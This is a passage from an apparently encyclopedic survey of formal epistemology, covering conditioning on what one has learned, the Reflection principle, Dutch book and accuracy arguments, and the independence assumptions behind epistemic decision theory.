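The host opens door 3 with probability 1/6 + 1/3 = 1/2. Conditioning on his opening door 3 gives door 1 a probability of (1/6) / (1/2) = 1/3 and door 2 a probability of 2/3, so she should switch to door 2. The host always opens door 3 if the prize is behind door 2, but only half the time if it is behind door 1. His opening door 3 is therefore evidence for door 2, as well as ruling out door 3.

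The contestant's credence in door 1 should depend on how the host chooses which door to open. If he opens door 3 with probability q when the prize is behind door 1, her credence should be q / (1 + q). This is 1/3 if q is 1/2, and 0 if q is 0, meaning that he opens door 3 only when he has to. If he opens door 3 whenever he can, q is 1 and her credence should be 1/2, the same as in the smaller model, because he then tells her that the prize is not behind door 3 exactly when that is true.

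Hutchison (1999), in *What Are Conditional Probabilities Conditional Upon?*, makes the same point about a family chosen at random from all families with two children. The probability of two boys is 1/4, and the probability of at least one boy is 3/4. Conditioning on "at least one boy" gives two boys a probability of 1/3. But we should condition on how we found out that there is a boy:

| How we learn about one child's sex | Probability of being shown a boy | Probability of two boys, once shown one |
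|---|---|---|
| An informant shows a boy if there is one | 3/4 | 1/3 |
| Someone picks one of the children at random | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| An informant shows a girl if there is one | 1/4 | 1 |

According to Hutchison, conditioning on "at least one boy" gives the right probability for a different case, in which we discover that the family was chosen at random from families with at least one boy and not from all two-child families. He also notes a gap in de Finetti's account of conditional probability, which uses bets that are called off if the condition is false. Such a bet stands whenever the condition is true, whether or not anyone knows it. A bet on door 1 that is called off if the prize is behind door 3 has a fair price of half the stake. If the bet instead stands only when the host opens door 3, the fair price is a third of the stake.

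The difference between a fact being true and an agent learning it also matters in the Sleeping Beauty problem. Suppose that on waking she assigns probability 1/2 to heads, 1/4 to tails and Monday, and 1/4 to tails and Tuesday. By the ratio formula, her probability of heads given that it is Monday is (1/2) / (3/4) = 2/3. Adam Elga argued that after learning that it is Monday she should assign heads 1/2, and concluded that her credence in heads on waking should be 1/3. Halpern objects that the probability of heads given that it is Monday may differ from its probability given that she learns that it is Monday. The simplest model has one history for heads and one for tails, and she doesn't learn the day in either, so representing her learning it requires adding histories in which she does.

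None of these examples requires a credence proposition. If the contestant is sure to hear the host correctly, she can condition on "the host opened door 3". But "I am now certain that the prize is not behind door 3" is true in exactly the same states, so if the model includes her credences after the announcement, she can condition on that instead.

### Conditioning on having learned

In 1998 Matthias Hild proposed auto-epistemic conditionalization, a rule that always takes the learning itself into account. Zendejas Medina (2023) states it clearly in *Just as Planned*. Let L(E) be the proposition that E is the strongest thing you learn on some occasion. If you learn E, your new credence in A should be c(A given L(E)), whereas the ordinary rule is to adopt c(A given E). The two rules agree if you are certain in advance that you will learn E if and only if E is true. Schoenfield (2017), in *Conditionalization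 Does Not (in General) Maximize Expected Accuracy*, proves that you have this certainty about everything you might learn exactly when you are certain both that whatever you learn will be true and that exactly one of the propositions you might learn is true. Someone about to look at a coin meets both conditions. The Monty Hall contestant does not meet the second, because "not door 2" and "not door 3" are both true when the prize is behind door 1.

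Ordinary learning often fails to meet the second condition too. In Schoenfield's example, you turn on the radio and may learn that it is raining in Singapore, but it could be raining there without your learning it. The same problem arises if what you learn is instead that the radio is reporting rain, since the radio might report it while you hear only static. It can arise even for facts about your own experience, since you might hear the reporter's accent without noticing it.

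The two rules can agree about a particular proposition. In an example from Gallow, a ball is equally likely to be under any of three cups, and you try to peek under one of them. You might see the ball under a particular cup, see that a particular cup is empty, or see nothing, and Gallow treats these seven outcomes as equally likely. Suppose you see that cup 1 is empty. Both rules give each of the other cups 1/2, because you were equally likely to see this whichever of them hid the ball. But conditioning only on "the ball is not under cup 1" gives you a credence of only 3/14 that you learned this. When what you learn is sure to be true, the rules disagree about a proposition A after you learn E only if, given E, the fact that you learned E is further evidence about A.

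Schoenfield also shows that before you learn anything, Hild's rule is the plan with the highest expected accuracy. The proof requires a measure of accuracy on which every probability function assigns itself a higher expected accuracy than it assigns any other. One such measure is squared error, which measures inaccuracy as the squared difference between a credence and the truth value, 1 or 0. If a contestant will have credence 1/2 that the prize is behind door 1 whatever the host does, the expected inaccuracy of that credence is 0.25. With a credence of 1/3, it is 1/3 × 4/9 + 2/3 × 1/9, or about 0.22.

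Hild also gave a betting argument. Suppose the contestant plans to condition on "not door 2" or "not door 3", whichever the host announces. Consider a ticket that pays a dollar if the prize is behind door 1. She will sell it for about 33 cents before the host opens a door and buy it back for 50 cents after he opens one. She loses about 17 cents wherever the prize is, and she could have foreseen this.

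### When you cannot tell what you have learned

When you learn E, Hild's rule makes you certain that you have learned E. Zendejas Medina objects that you may learn E without learning that you learned it. Suppose you open your eyes and seem to see your hand. On Timothy Williamson's view of evidence, you learn that you have a hand if you really see it, but only that you seem to see one if a demon is deceiving you. Since you learn only the weaker fact when you are deceived, Hild's rule makes the victim certain of the deception, although nothing in the experience reveals it.

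Zendejas Medina compares this with poker. A player may rightly plan to raise the bet if she has the best hand, but she is not required to raise if she doesn't know she has it. He argues that a plan for what to believe if you have learned E likewise doesn't bind you until you learn that you have learned E. He concludes that you should condition on E even if you cannot tell that E is your evidence. A defender of Hild's rule can reply that the example misdescribes the evidence, and that in both cases you learn only that you seem to see a hand.

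The objection doesn't affect the answer to the Monty Hall problem, because the contestant learns what the host told her. If she includes this in her evidence, the ordinary rule also gives 1/3. Gallow points out that if "evidence" means everything you may now rationally be certain of, Hild's rule amounts to ordinary conditioning on all your evidence. The two rules differ only if you can learn something without being able to tell that you have learned it.

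Gallow argues that ordinary conditioning lets people delude themselves when they may be unable to tell what they have learned, and he therefore rejects it for such people. He takes an example from Bernhard Salow. You would like to believe that you are popular, but your credence is only 1/3. You ask a friend who knows the truth to put a ball under cup 2 if you are popular, and otherwise to put it under cup 1 or cup 3, depending on a coin toss. The friend then shows you that one of cups 1 and 3 is empty. If you learn only that this cup is empty, and condition on that, your credence that you are popular rises to 1/2, whichever cup it is. Repeating the procedure raises it to 2/3, then 4/5, then 8/9, whether or not you are popular.

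Gallow doesn't think Hild's rule suits them either, because the arguments for it assume that you are certain to carry out your plan correctly. Ann can't be certain of that, since she misreads the barometer one time in ten. Following Hild's rule perfectly would mean having credence 0.8 in rain whenever the dial shows falling, but she will sometimes respond as if it showed steady. Gallow compares only the plans that someone like Ann can carry out, taking likely mistakes into account. Under the best of these plans, if Ann takes the dial to show falling, she has credence 0.9 that it did and 0.1 that it showed steady. Her credence in rain is then 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74, which is also the probability the eight-state model gave for rain conditional on a noon credence of 0.8.

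Hild showed that his rule is equivalent to Reflection, which says to defer now to the credences you will have later. In *Superconditioning*, Huttegger (2024) proves that a theorist can represent a person's change of opinion as conditioning in a suitable model if and only if a general form of Reflection connects her earlier credences with the set of credences she might have later.

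## Expectations of one's future credences

The philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed Reflection in 1984. It has a conditional form and a weaker expectation form.

### From the conditional form to the expectation form

Let c₀ be Ann's credences at breakfast and c₁ her credences at noon. The conditional form requires that

c₀(A given c₁(A) = r) = r

for every proposition A and every number r for which the condition has positive probability. The expectation form requires that

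c₀(A) = sum over r of r × c₀(c₁(A) = r).

The second follows from the first. Ann's noon credence in A will have exactly one value, so by the law of total probability

c₀(A) = sum over r of c₀(A given c₁(A) = r) × c₀(c₁(A) = r).

The conditional form lets us replace the first factor in each term with r, which gives the expectation form. In the four-state model, Ann's breakfast credence in rain is 0.5, the average of her two possible noon credences, 0.8 and 0.2.

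Some physicists who defend QBism rely on this derivation. QBism treats quantum probabilities as an agent's personal credences about the results of her own actions. DeBrota, Fuchs and Schack (2023), in *Quantum Dynamics Happens Only on Paper*, and Weiss (2026), in *Redesigning Quantum Theory*, use Reflection to argue that when an agent assigns a dynamics to a system, she is judging that a certain measurement made in the meantime would not change her present odds.

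Van Fraassen defended Reflection with a Dutch book, a set of bets that the agent considers fair when she makes them but that together are sure to lose her money. In the simplest case, Ann has credence 0.5 in rain and already knows that her credence will be 0.8 at noon. She will accept 50 cents now for a ticket that pays a dollar if it rains, and she will pay 80 cents for the same ticket at noon, so she loses 30 cents whether or not it rains.

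If Ann doesn't know what her noon credence in rain will be, the bookmaker needs one more bet. Suppose she thinks it equally likely to be 0.8 or 0.2, and her breakfast credence in rain is 0.5 given either value. At breakfast she sells, for 50 cents, a dollar ticket on rain that is void unless her noon credence is 0.8. She also bets 15 cents at even odds that it will be 0.8. If it is, she buys a dollar ticket on rain for 80 cents at noon, loses 30 cents on the two tickets and wins 15 cents on the side bet. If it is 0.2, the first ticket is void and she loses the side bet. She loses 15 cents overall in both cases.

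### Why a correct average is not enough

If Ann ignores her noon opinion, she satisfies the expectation form for rain but violates it for the proposition "it will rain and my noon credence in rain will be 0.8". Her present credence in this proposition is 0.25, while her expected noon credence in it is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4.

If an agent is sure that she will be introspective at noon and satisfies the expectation form for every proposition, she also satisfies the conditional form. Let T be the set of states in which she has one particular credence function at noon, and let r be the value that function gives to A. By the expectation form, her present credence in "A and T" is the average of her noon credences in it. Outside T, she is certain at noon that she is outside T, so her noon credence in "A and T" is 0. Inside T, she is certain of T, so her noon credence in "A and T" is r. The average is therefore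 r × c₀(T), and dividing by c₀(T) gives c₀(A given T) = r.

This proof fails without introspection. With a prior of 1/2, Samet's two-state agent satisfies the expectation form for all four propositions in the model. But her later credence in rain is 1/3 if it is going to rain and 2/3 if it is not, so

c₀(rain given c₁(rain) = 1/3) = 1,

where the conditional form requires 1/3. Her prior is the correct average of later credences that point the wrong way in both states.

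Samet's main theorem identifies the agents whose earlier credences fully agree with their later ones. Game theorists usually describe a Bayesian agent by two conditions: she is certain of her own later credences, and her prior satisfies the expectation form for every proposition. She then behaves as if she had conditioned her prior on the fact that she now has the credences she has. Samet proves that an agent meets both conditions if and only if, for any propositions E and F and numbers p and q,

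c₀(E given c₁(E) ≥ p and c₁(F) ≥ q) ≥ p

whenever the condition has positive probability. Gaifman had obtained very similar results in the 1980s, as Samet discovered after deriving the theorem.

To prove that the requirement is sufficient, Samet first lets F be the negation of E. The two bounds then confine the agent's later credence in E to an interval, and her present credence in E, given those bounds, must lie in that interval too. Dividing the range from 0 to 1 into ever shorter intervals shows that her present credence is the average of her later ones. Certainty about her later credences follows from the two-bound argument already given for Self-Respect.

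The theorem requires conditions about two propositions at a time. Suppose the afternoon will bring rain, snow or neither, each with a prior of 1/3:

| Actual weather | Noon credence in rain | In snow | In neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Snow | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Neither | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |

Ann's noon credence in rain is 1/2 in two equally likely states, and it rains in one of them, so her present credence in rain given that fact is 1/2. The same check succeeds for every other single proposition. But only in the rain state does she give 1/2 to both rain and snow. Given that pair of credences, her present credence in snow is 0. (In the example that Samet prints, the agent gives nothing to the actual state and 1/2 to each of the others. That example fails even the check on single propositions, because rain is impossible given that her credence in it is 1/2.)

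The theorem does not assume that the agent changed her mind because she learned a fact. Patrick Maher wrote in 1993 that a change of opinion can satisfy Reflection even when the person has not conditioned on any proposition. Samet replies that there is a proposition she has conditioned on, namely that she now has these credences. On this view, her certainty about her own credences is a result of the change, not its cause.

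### What later credences are worth

The two forms of Reflection require present and later credences to agree. We can also ask whether a person would do better, by her present credences, to postpone a decision. Suppose a ticket costs 60 cents and pays a dollar if it rains (or, for the coin agent, if the coin landed heads). Each of the agents below has a present credence of 0.5 that the ticket will pay, and so would refuse it now.

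| Agent | When she will buy the ticket later | Expected gain by her present credences |
|---|---|---|
| Ann in the four-state model | If her noon credence is 0.8 | 0.5 × (80 − 60) = 10 cents |
| Samet's agent | Only if it is going to stay dry | 0.5 × (−60) = −30 cents |
| The coin agent | Only if the coin landed heads | 0.5 × (100 − 60) = 20 cents |

Samet's agent should pay up to 30 cents to prevent her later self from deciding. Even buying the ticket now, at an expected loss of 10 cents, would be better than letting her later self decide. Satisfying the expectation form does not protect her, because it constrains the average of her later credences but not which credence she has in each state.

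The coin agent, who becomes certain of heads if the coin landed heads and otherwise stays at 0.5, has the opposite combination. Her present credence in heads is 0.5 but her expected later credence is 0.75, so she violates the expectation form. Yet she expects any decision to go at least as well if she leaves it until later. If the coin landed tails, her credences will be the same as now, and she will choose an option that is best by those credences. If it landed heads, she will choose whatever is best given heads, which is at least as good in that case.

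Expected inaccuracy gives the same ranking. If the coin agent stays at 0.5, the squared error of her credence in heads is certain to be 0.25. Her expected error later is 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.125. Samet's agent also has an error of 0.25 now, but that error will later be 4/9 in both states.

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that free evidence never lowers the expected value of a decision. Suppose exactly one of several propositions must be true, and a person will learn which one and condition on it. The expected value of any fixed option is a weighted sum of its expected values given each proposition. If she waits to choose, she can take the best option for each proposition, so every term in the sum is at least as large as for a single option chosen now.

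Dorst (2016), in *Evidence*, points out that this proof assumes not only the rules of rational choice but also that the propositions the agent might learn do not overlap, which rules out uncertainty about what her evidence supports. The proof does not cover the coin agent or Samet's agent, and only one of them benefits from waiting. According to Zollman and Dorst, Huttegger showed in 2014 that agents who are introspective both now and later prefer to leave every decision to their later credences if and only if they satisfy Reflection. Molinari (2023), in *Trust the Evidence*, considers agents whose credences are not exact numbers. Good's theorem fails for them, so Molinari expresses the value of evidence through principles about deferring to one's better-informed self.

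### Trust without full agreement

Adam Elga weakened Reflection to allow for an adviser, or a later self, who is unsure of her own credences. Let π be a credence function she might have later. Elga's New Reflection requires

c₀(A given c₁ is π) = π(A given c₁ is π).

Under New Reflection, Ann adds the information that an opinion is her later opinion before she defers to it. But Samet's agent satisfies this principle. Let π be the credence function that gives rain 1/3. The agent will have π only if it is going to rain, so both sides of the equation are 1 for rain. New Reflection therefore permits her to defer to credences that she knows will be higher for the false outcome than for the true one.

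Dorst proposes a principle of intermediate strength, called Trust. In its simplest version, it requires

c₀(A given c₁(A) ≥ t) ≥ t.

If an agent conditions on her later credence in A being at least t, her present credence in A should be at least t. Samet's agent violates this principle, because her present credence in rain is 0 if she conditions on her later credence in rain being at least 2/3. The coin agent satisfies it. Her later credence in heads is at least 0.5 in both states, so conditioning on that leaves her present credence in heads at 0.5. If she conditions on her later credence being at least any higher threshold, her present credence in heads is 1.

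Trust also sets upper limits, since an upper limit on the credence in A is a lower limit on the credence in not-A. The coin agent shows that Trust still does not imply Reflection, even though a credence of exactly 0.5 is both at least and at most 0.5. Her present credence in tails is 1 given that her later credence in tails will be at least 0.5, and 0.5 given that it will be at most 0.5, so she respects both limits. But given that it will be exactly 0.5, her present credence in tails is 1, not the 0.5 that Reflection requires, because she will have that later credence only if the coin landed tails.

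Dorst's full principle, Trust, requires the same agreement under any further supposition. Suppose the credences in each state come from conditioning one background function on the evidence available in that state. Dorst proves that, in such models, Trust holds exactly when a person should expect, in every decision, to do at least as well by relying on the better-informed credences as by relying on their own. In *Deference Done Better*, Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021) look for a similar intermediate principle for deferring to experts who are unsure whether they deserve deference.

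Anyone who accepts Trust must reject Williamson's description of the unmarked clock, in which the warranted credences are certain to favour the wrong side. Dorst instead describes the glance in two stages. You first form a best guess about the hand's position and then a margin of error, and you may be unsure how much of the second stage your evidence settles. This leaves some doubt about what the evidence supports, but the hand's position alone no longer determines your evidence.

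### Three ways to arrange the bets

The coin agent's later credences cannot make her decisions worse, judged by her current credences, but a bookmaker may still be able to exploit the gap between her current credence in heads, 0.5, and her expected later credence, 0.75. Zollman and Dorst compare her with an unstable agent, who expects the same later credences in heads but always knows her own credences. To keep this knowledge after tails, the unstable agent must give credence 0.5 to a state she had ruled out, in which the coin landed heads and she failed to become certain of it.

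In the first set-up, the agent posts a price for each ticket, equal to her credence, and the bookmaker chooses whether to buy or sell. Today he pays her 50 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if the coin lands heads. If her price tomorrow is a dollar, he makes no further trade and collects a dollar on his ticket. If it is still 50 cents, the coin landed tails, and he sells her two worthless tickets on heads for 50 cents each. Both agents lose 50 cents in either case.

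The coin agent has a defence. When she is about to post a price of 50 cents, she can infer that the coin landed tails and lower her price to zero. The unstable agent cannot do this because she already knows that her credence is 0.5, and her new doubts have made that credence compatible with heads.

Zollman and Dorst see a dilemma for anyone who uses the coin agent to argue against Reflection. If she revises her credences whenever she is about to act on them, her present credences satisfy Reflection with respect to the ones she ends up with, and the violation lasts only a moment. If she does not revise them, the bookmaker can exploit her.

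In the second set-up, the bookmaker proposes the prices and the agent accepts any bet she considers fair or better. Today he pays her $5 for ten tickets that each pay $1 if the coin lands heads. Tomorrow he offers to sell one back for 99 cents. She accepts only if the coin landed heads, in which case she ends up $4.99 poorer. If she refuses, the coin landed tails, and he sells her twenty of the same tickets for $10, leaving her $5 poorer. The coin agent can again avoid the sure loss by learning from her refusal of the 99-cent offer.

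The third set-up removes this source of information. The bookmaker must decide today which bets to offer on each day, whatever the agent does in the meantime. He can still exploit the unstable agent:

| | Heads, and she becomes certain | Heads, but she stays at 0.5 | Tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today's bet | −$1 | −$100 | $2 |
| Tomorrow's bet | $0 | $7 | −$3 |
| Total | −$1 | −$93 | −$1 |

Today she gives the middle column no credence, so the first bet has an expected gain of 50 cents. If the coin lands tails, she will give the middle and last columns a credence of 0.5 each, and the second bet will have an expected gain of $2. She accepts both bets and loses at least a dollar in every state.

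No such set of bets can guarantee the coin agent a loss. She accepts today's bet only if its expected gain is at least zero by her present credences. Tomorrow she will choose whether to take another bet, and by her present credences the expected gain from that choice is also at least zero. Her expected total gain is therefore at least zero, so she cannot lose in every state.

Samet's agent satisfies the expectation form but has no such protection. Tomorrow the bookmaker offers a one-dollar ticket on rain and another on no rain, each for 60 cents. If it is going to rain, she buys only the second, and if it is not, she buys only the first, so she loses 60 cents either way. The third set-up therefore agrees with the calculations about the value of waiting, not with the expectation form.

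Whether the coin agent is coherent depends on which set-up is the fair test. The usual rule is that the bookmaker may not know more than the agent. In the first two set-ups, he uses only information that her behaviour reveals, so it seems she should be able to use that information too. This assumes they both know that her behaviour reliably indicates her credences.

Zollman and Dorst therefore consider agents whose actions are noisy. In one model, a person with credence 0.6 in rain acts as if her credence were 0.6 plus a random error. In another, she imagines a few possible outcomes, each with a 0.6 chance of being rain, and acts as if her credence were the proportion that are rain. If she accepts an even-money bet on rain, she can't be sure that her credence is at least 0.5, and she may remain unsure of her credences however often she acts.

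Noise also stops the Dutch book test from working. Someone with credence 0.75 in heads and 0.75 in tails will usually buy both tickets at prices matching her credences, but she may by chance refuse one, so no series of offers is certain to cost her money. Zollman and Dorst suggest examining the underlying credences as if there were no noise. If the bookmaker knows the agent's credences today but learns nothing about them tomorrow, only the bets of the third set-up are possible. Zollman and Dorst worry that this restriction looks chosen to produce the result.

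The coin agent could also change her credences to satisfy Reflection, but most ways of doing so make her worse off. If she raises her present credence in heads to 0.75, and still plans to keep her present credence if the coin landed tails, her expected later credence becomes 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.9375. If she keeps raising her present credence, it equals her expected later credence only when she is certain of heads. If she instead ignores the outcome and stays at 0.5 even if the coin landed heads, she satisfies Reflection but gives up the 20 cents she expects to gain from the 60-cent ticket. Inferring tails from her own doubt is better than both. If she cannot make that inference, she has a good reason to go on violating Reflection.

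### Forgetting, drugs and expected mistakes

The coin agent's violation is harmless because her later credences are at least as good as her present ones. But people often have reason to expect their credences to get worse. *Distorted Reflection* (Briggs 2009) collects examples. In one by Christensen, a drug will make you 0.99 confident that you can fly by flapping your arms. In another, by William Talbott, you are eating spaghetti now but will later forget it. Because you have spaghetti on one evening in ten, your later credence that you ate it tonight will be 0.1. Reflection would require you to be 0.99 confident now that you will be able to fly, and only 0.1 confident that you are eating spaghetti tonight.

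Frank Arntzenius showed that the trouble can arise without forgetting. In his example, monks toss a fair coin to decide whether you travel to Shangri-La by the mountains or by the sea. If you go by sea, they will replace your memories of the sea with memories of the mountains. You are now on the mountain path and certain of it. When you arrive, you will remember the mountains correctly but be unable to tell whether the memory is genuine, so your credence that you came that way will fall to 1/2.

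One response is to reject all betting arguments that combine bets made at different times. Christensen compares a person whose credences change with two people who disagree, and neither case involves a contradiction. Briggs objects that inference and planning require a person's earlier and later opinions to fit together better than those of two strangers. Briggs therefore keeps the betting argument for conditioning and looks for a flaw found only in the argument for Reflection.

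Briggs tests an agent's bets by holding them fixed and working out how they would turn out in every state, including those where she would have bet differently. Suppose that the Ann who regards her noon opinion as irrelevant in fact has a noon credence of 0.2. She makes only the two breakfast bets and loses 15 cents. The same two bets would have won her 65 cents if her noon credence had been 0.8 and the afternoon dry. Her loss therefore comes from how her bets fit with what she will come to believe, not from how they fit together. Briggs calls this self-doubt, as opposed to incoherence. Someone who plans not to condition fails the test, provided that she cannot mistake her evidence. Someone who merely suspects that she will not condition passes it, and if she has good reason for the suspicion, her self-doubt is no fault.

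Briggs's Qualified Reflection keeps the conditional form for agents who are certain that they will condition on what they learn and that what they learn will be true. The principle then follows from the probability rules, provided that the agent knows her present credences and that the propositions she might learn cover every case without overlapping. The drug and spaghetti cases are no longer counterexamples, because in both you expect not to condition on true evidence.

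Few people are certain that they will always condition correctly, so Briggs adds a version for everyone else:

c₀(A given c₁(A) = r) = r − D.

Here D is the amount by which the agent expects r to exceed the credence her evidence would support, given that her later credence is r. In the eight-state model, Ann misreads the barometer one time in ten, and at noon she ignores this chance of error. Given a noon credence of 0.8, there is a 0.9 chance that the barometer is falling, which supports a credence of 0.8, and a 0.1 chance that it is steady, which supports 0.2. So D = 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06, and her present credence in rain, given that noon credence, should be 0.8 − 0.06 = 0.74, the same value calculated directly from the model. In the drug example, your later confidence is no evidence that you can fly, so subtracting D removes the drug's whole effect and leaves your present credence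 unchanged.

Briggs calls this equation Distorted Reflection. It follows from the definition of conditional probability and holds for every probability function, so it is a method of calculation that rules none of them out. It also shows how Reflection can hold by luck. A person who expects to overrate her evidence as often and as badly as she underrates it may have a D of 0, even though she does not expect to condition correctly on any particular occasion.

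Qualified Reflection still has an uncomfortable result in one of the examples. A scientist at a small university has strong evidence for a discovery, but knows that most scientists in her position come to doubt their discoveries within three months, and with good reason. If she expects to receive true evidence that isn't misleading and to respond to it correctly, Qualified Reflection requires her to lower her confidence now. Some philosophers think she should wait for the evidence. Briggs accepts the requirement, which seems right because the record of similar discoveries is evidence she already has.

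Van Fraassen (1995) kept the principle despite such cases. He compares them to the story of Ulysses, who foresaw that the sirens' song would impair him, and answers them with an argument that does not rely on Dutch books.

### Deferring to one's past credences

Briggs's qualification leaves open what a person should think after she has forgotten something. Spohn fills this gap by reversing the direction of time. His backward-looking principle is

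c₁(A given her earlier credence function was c₀) = c₀(A),

for worldly propositions A and for changes that the person herself considers to be for the worse. If you have forgotten the spaghetti and someone proves to you that you were 0.99 sure of it at the time, you should return to 0.99. For changes that she considers to be for the better, Spohn keeps van Fraassen's principle. He also adds that, given an opinion she considers inferior, she should keep the one she has. This covers the drug.

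The backward-looking principle also has an expectation form. If you have forgotten what you ate, your credence that it was spaghetti should equal the average of the credences you think you may have had at dinner, weighted by their probabilities. If there is a 0.1 chance that you were certain it was spaghetti and a 0.9 chance that you were certain it was something else, your credence should be 0.1. In Spohn's example, it would be incoherent to say that your dentist's appointment is probably on Wednesday but that yesterday, before you forgot, you were quite sure it was on Tuesday.

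Briggs's conditions concern conditioning on true evidence, whereas Spohn lets the person judge which of her opinions is better. His version can therefore cover hunches and changes of judgment that involve no identifiable evidence. But it doesn't protect someone who mistakes the effects of a drug for insight, without a separate argument that she has misjudged the change.

Spohn thinks every simple change in credence is either for the better or for the worse, because credences have only one standard, truth. Many real changes are mixed. Suppose Ann forgets on Monday what the forecast said, and on Tuesday sees dark clouds. On Sunday she cannot fully trust her Tuesday opinion, because it will leave out the forecast, but she cannot dismiss it either, because it will reflect the clouds. She would have to defer to the credence she would have on Tuesday if she saw the clouds and still remembered the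 forecast. Spohn leaves open how to include such merely possible credences in the model.

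## The assumption that opinions and the world are independent

The earlier calculations compared Ann's possible credences in rain while holding the weather fixed. They assumed that a wet afternoon would be wet whether her credence was 0.8 or 0.2. Most theories of rational belief make some assumption of this kind, usually called independence. But the term covers at least four different claims, and an agent can satisfy some without satisfying the others.

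### Four kinds of independence

1. Free combination: any credence can occur with any state of the world.
2. No influence: having a credence in a proposition does not make the proposition any more or less likely to be true.
3. No correlation: an agent's credence in a proposition is no sign of whether it is true.
4. No extra evidence: given the evidence the agent has, her credence is no further sign of whether the proposition is true.

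The four-state rain model satisfies free combination for the two noon credences it includes, because each occurs both with rain and without it. The model's probabilities don't determine whether Ann's credence influences the weather, since the same four numbers would fit a world in which her confidence brought on the rain. We rule out that influence because of what we know about weather.

The no-correlation assumption is false in the model. Ann's noon credence in rain is 0.8 with probability 0.5, and rain also has probability 0.5. If the two were independent, the probability of both would be 0.25, but it is 0.4. More generally, if an agent's later credences satisfy Reflection, the covariance between her credence and the truth value (1 for true, 0 for false) equals the variance of her credence, which is 0.09 for Ann. The covariance is the average of credence times truth value, minus the product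 of their averages. It is positive whenever the agent's later credence could take more than one value, so a well-informed agent always violates the no-correlation assumption.

Ann would not want to satisfy it either. If all four states had probability 0.25, her noon credence would have an expected inaccuracy of 0.5 × 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.64 = 0.34. She would do better to stay at 0.5, where her inaccuracy is certain to be 0.25. In the original model, her noon credence has an expected inaccuracy of only 0.16.

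We can test for extra evidence only if the states specify the agent's evidence, as they do in the eight-state model, which includes the barometer as well as Ann's credence. If the barometer is falling, the probability of rain is 0.36 / 0.45 = 0.8 when her credence is 0.8, and 0.04 / 0.05 = 0.8 when she has misread the dial and her credence is 0.2. Bob therefore learns nothing more about rain by asking Ann if he can see the dial himself, but her credence is useful if he can't, because the probability of rain is 0.74 when her credence is 0.8 and 0.26 when it is 0.2.

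A credence can also influence an outcome without being extra evidence about it, or the reverse. Suppose a student's test scores give her a 0.7 chance of passing an exam. If confidence steadies her nerves, her credence both influences the result and is extra evidence about it. Suppose instead that she is falling ill without having noticed, and the illness makes her both gloomier about the exam and more likely to fail. Her gloom is then a sign that she will fail, though it doesn't cause her to. In a third version, confidence steadies the nerves but is most common among students who have revised least. These two tendencies could cancel out, so that her credence influences the result without being extra evidence about it.

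Greaves's pure observer is an agent whose beliefs neither influence the facts they are about nor provide evidence about those facts beyond what she already has. Ann is a pure observer when she reads her barometer. A pure observer's credences can be as closely correlated with the truth as her evidence allows.

People's opinions can affect the things they are about. Carr, in *Epistemic Utility Theory and the Aim of Belief*, mentions an out-of-work actor auditioning for the part of a frightened prisoner. He is more likely to get the part if he believes he won't, because his fear will then be real. Similarly, if you set trends, your belief that something is cool can make it cool. What you expect to do is also at least evidence about what you will do.

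Even free combination fails when the states include propositions about the agent's own credences, because nobody can have a credence of 0.2 in rain in a state where her credence in rain is 0.8. As Carr notes, a theorist can still calculate how far any credence function is from the truth at any world, including worlds where the agent has a different function or doesn't exist. So every combination can be evaluated mathematically, including those that could not occur.

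### Rows and columns

Savage's theory represents a decision as a table with a row for each act and a column for each state. In the words of the encyclopedia article *Decision Theory*, the agent "decides the row, the world decides the column". Thoma likewise describes the states as conditions outside the agent's control. The expected utility of an act is

sum over s of c(s) × u(act, s),

where u is the value of the result. The weight c(s) is the same in every row.

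Konek and Levinstein, in *The Foundations of Epistemic Decision Theory*, show what happens if someone ignores this restriction. You are deciding whether to turn on your oven, and you take the states to be that you eat heartily and that you go hungry. Let eating be worth 10 and the gas cost 1:

| | Eat heartily | Go hungry |
|---|---|---|
| Leave oven off | 10 | 0 |
| Turn oven on | 9 | −1 |

Leaving the oven off is better by 1 in each column, so it has the higher expected utility whenever you use the same probability of eating in both rows. That is a mistake, because you are less likely to eat with the oven off. If you are sure to go hungry with it off and have a 0.9 chance of eating with it on, leaving it off has an expected utility of 0 and turning it on has 0.9 × 9 − 0.1 × 1 = 8. Konek and Levinstein report that Savage insisted on the restriction, although it isn't explicit in his formalism.

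Later theories let the weights vary with the act. Skyrms (1990) reports in *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision* that Richard Jeffrey originally meant his system for cases in which states are not independent of acts, and that it avoids causal concepts. It replaces c(s) with c(s given the act), and philosophers now call this approach evidential decision theory. Causal decision theory instead uses the probability that s would have if the agent performed the act. Evidential decision theory agrees with Savage's theory when the act is no evidence about the state, and causal decision theory agrees with it when the act has no influence on the state. Konek (2024), in *Bringing philosophy and IP into conversation*, discusses how to drop the restriction in a theory that starts from which gambles a person finds desirable.

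We can treat adopting a credence as if it were an act, and count it as better the less inaccurate it is, without supposing that people choose their credences. The two conditions then mean that this act gives no extra evidence about the world and has no influence on it. The pure observer needs both conditions because all three theories then agree about which credences are best for her, and we don't have to decide which theory is right.

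### Why the best credence is usually the probability

Accuracy arguments for the rules of rational belief begin with a short calculation. Suppose that A has probability p and an agent is considering a credence of x. Her expected inaccuracy is

p(1 − x)² + (1 − p)x² = (x − p)² + p(1 − p).

The last term doesn't contain x, so the sum is smallest when x = p. Theorists call squared error and other measures with this property strictly proper.

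The calculation works only if p stays the same as x varies. If the probability of A is f(x) when her credence is x, her expected inaccuracy is (x − f(x))² + f(x)(1 − f(x)), and both terms depend on x. Suppose the student's probability of passing is 0.4 + 0.4x. At a credence of 0.5, it is 0.6. If it stayed at 0.6, moving to a credence of 1 would raise her expected inaccuracy from 0.25 to 0.4. But moving to 1 would raise her probability of passing to 0.8, so her expected inaccuracy would fall to 0.2.

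The accuracy argument for conditioning uses the same assumption. A plan for responding to evidence gets a score in each state, and the probabilities of the states do not depend on which plan the agent adopts. Good's proof that free evidence never lowers the expected value of a decision also relies on this assumption, because the proof requires that looking at the evidence does not change the states.

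### Scoring rivals at the same world

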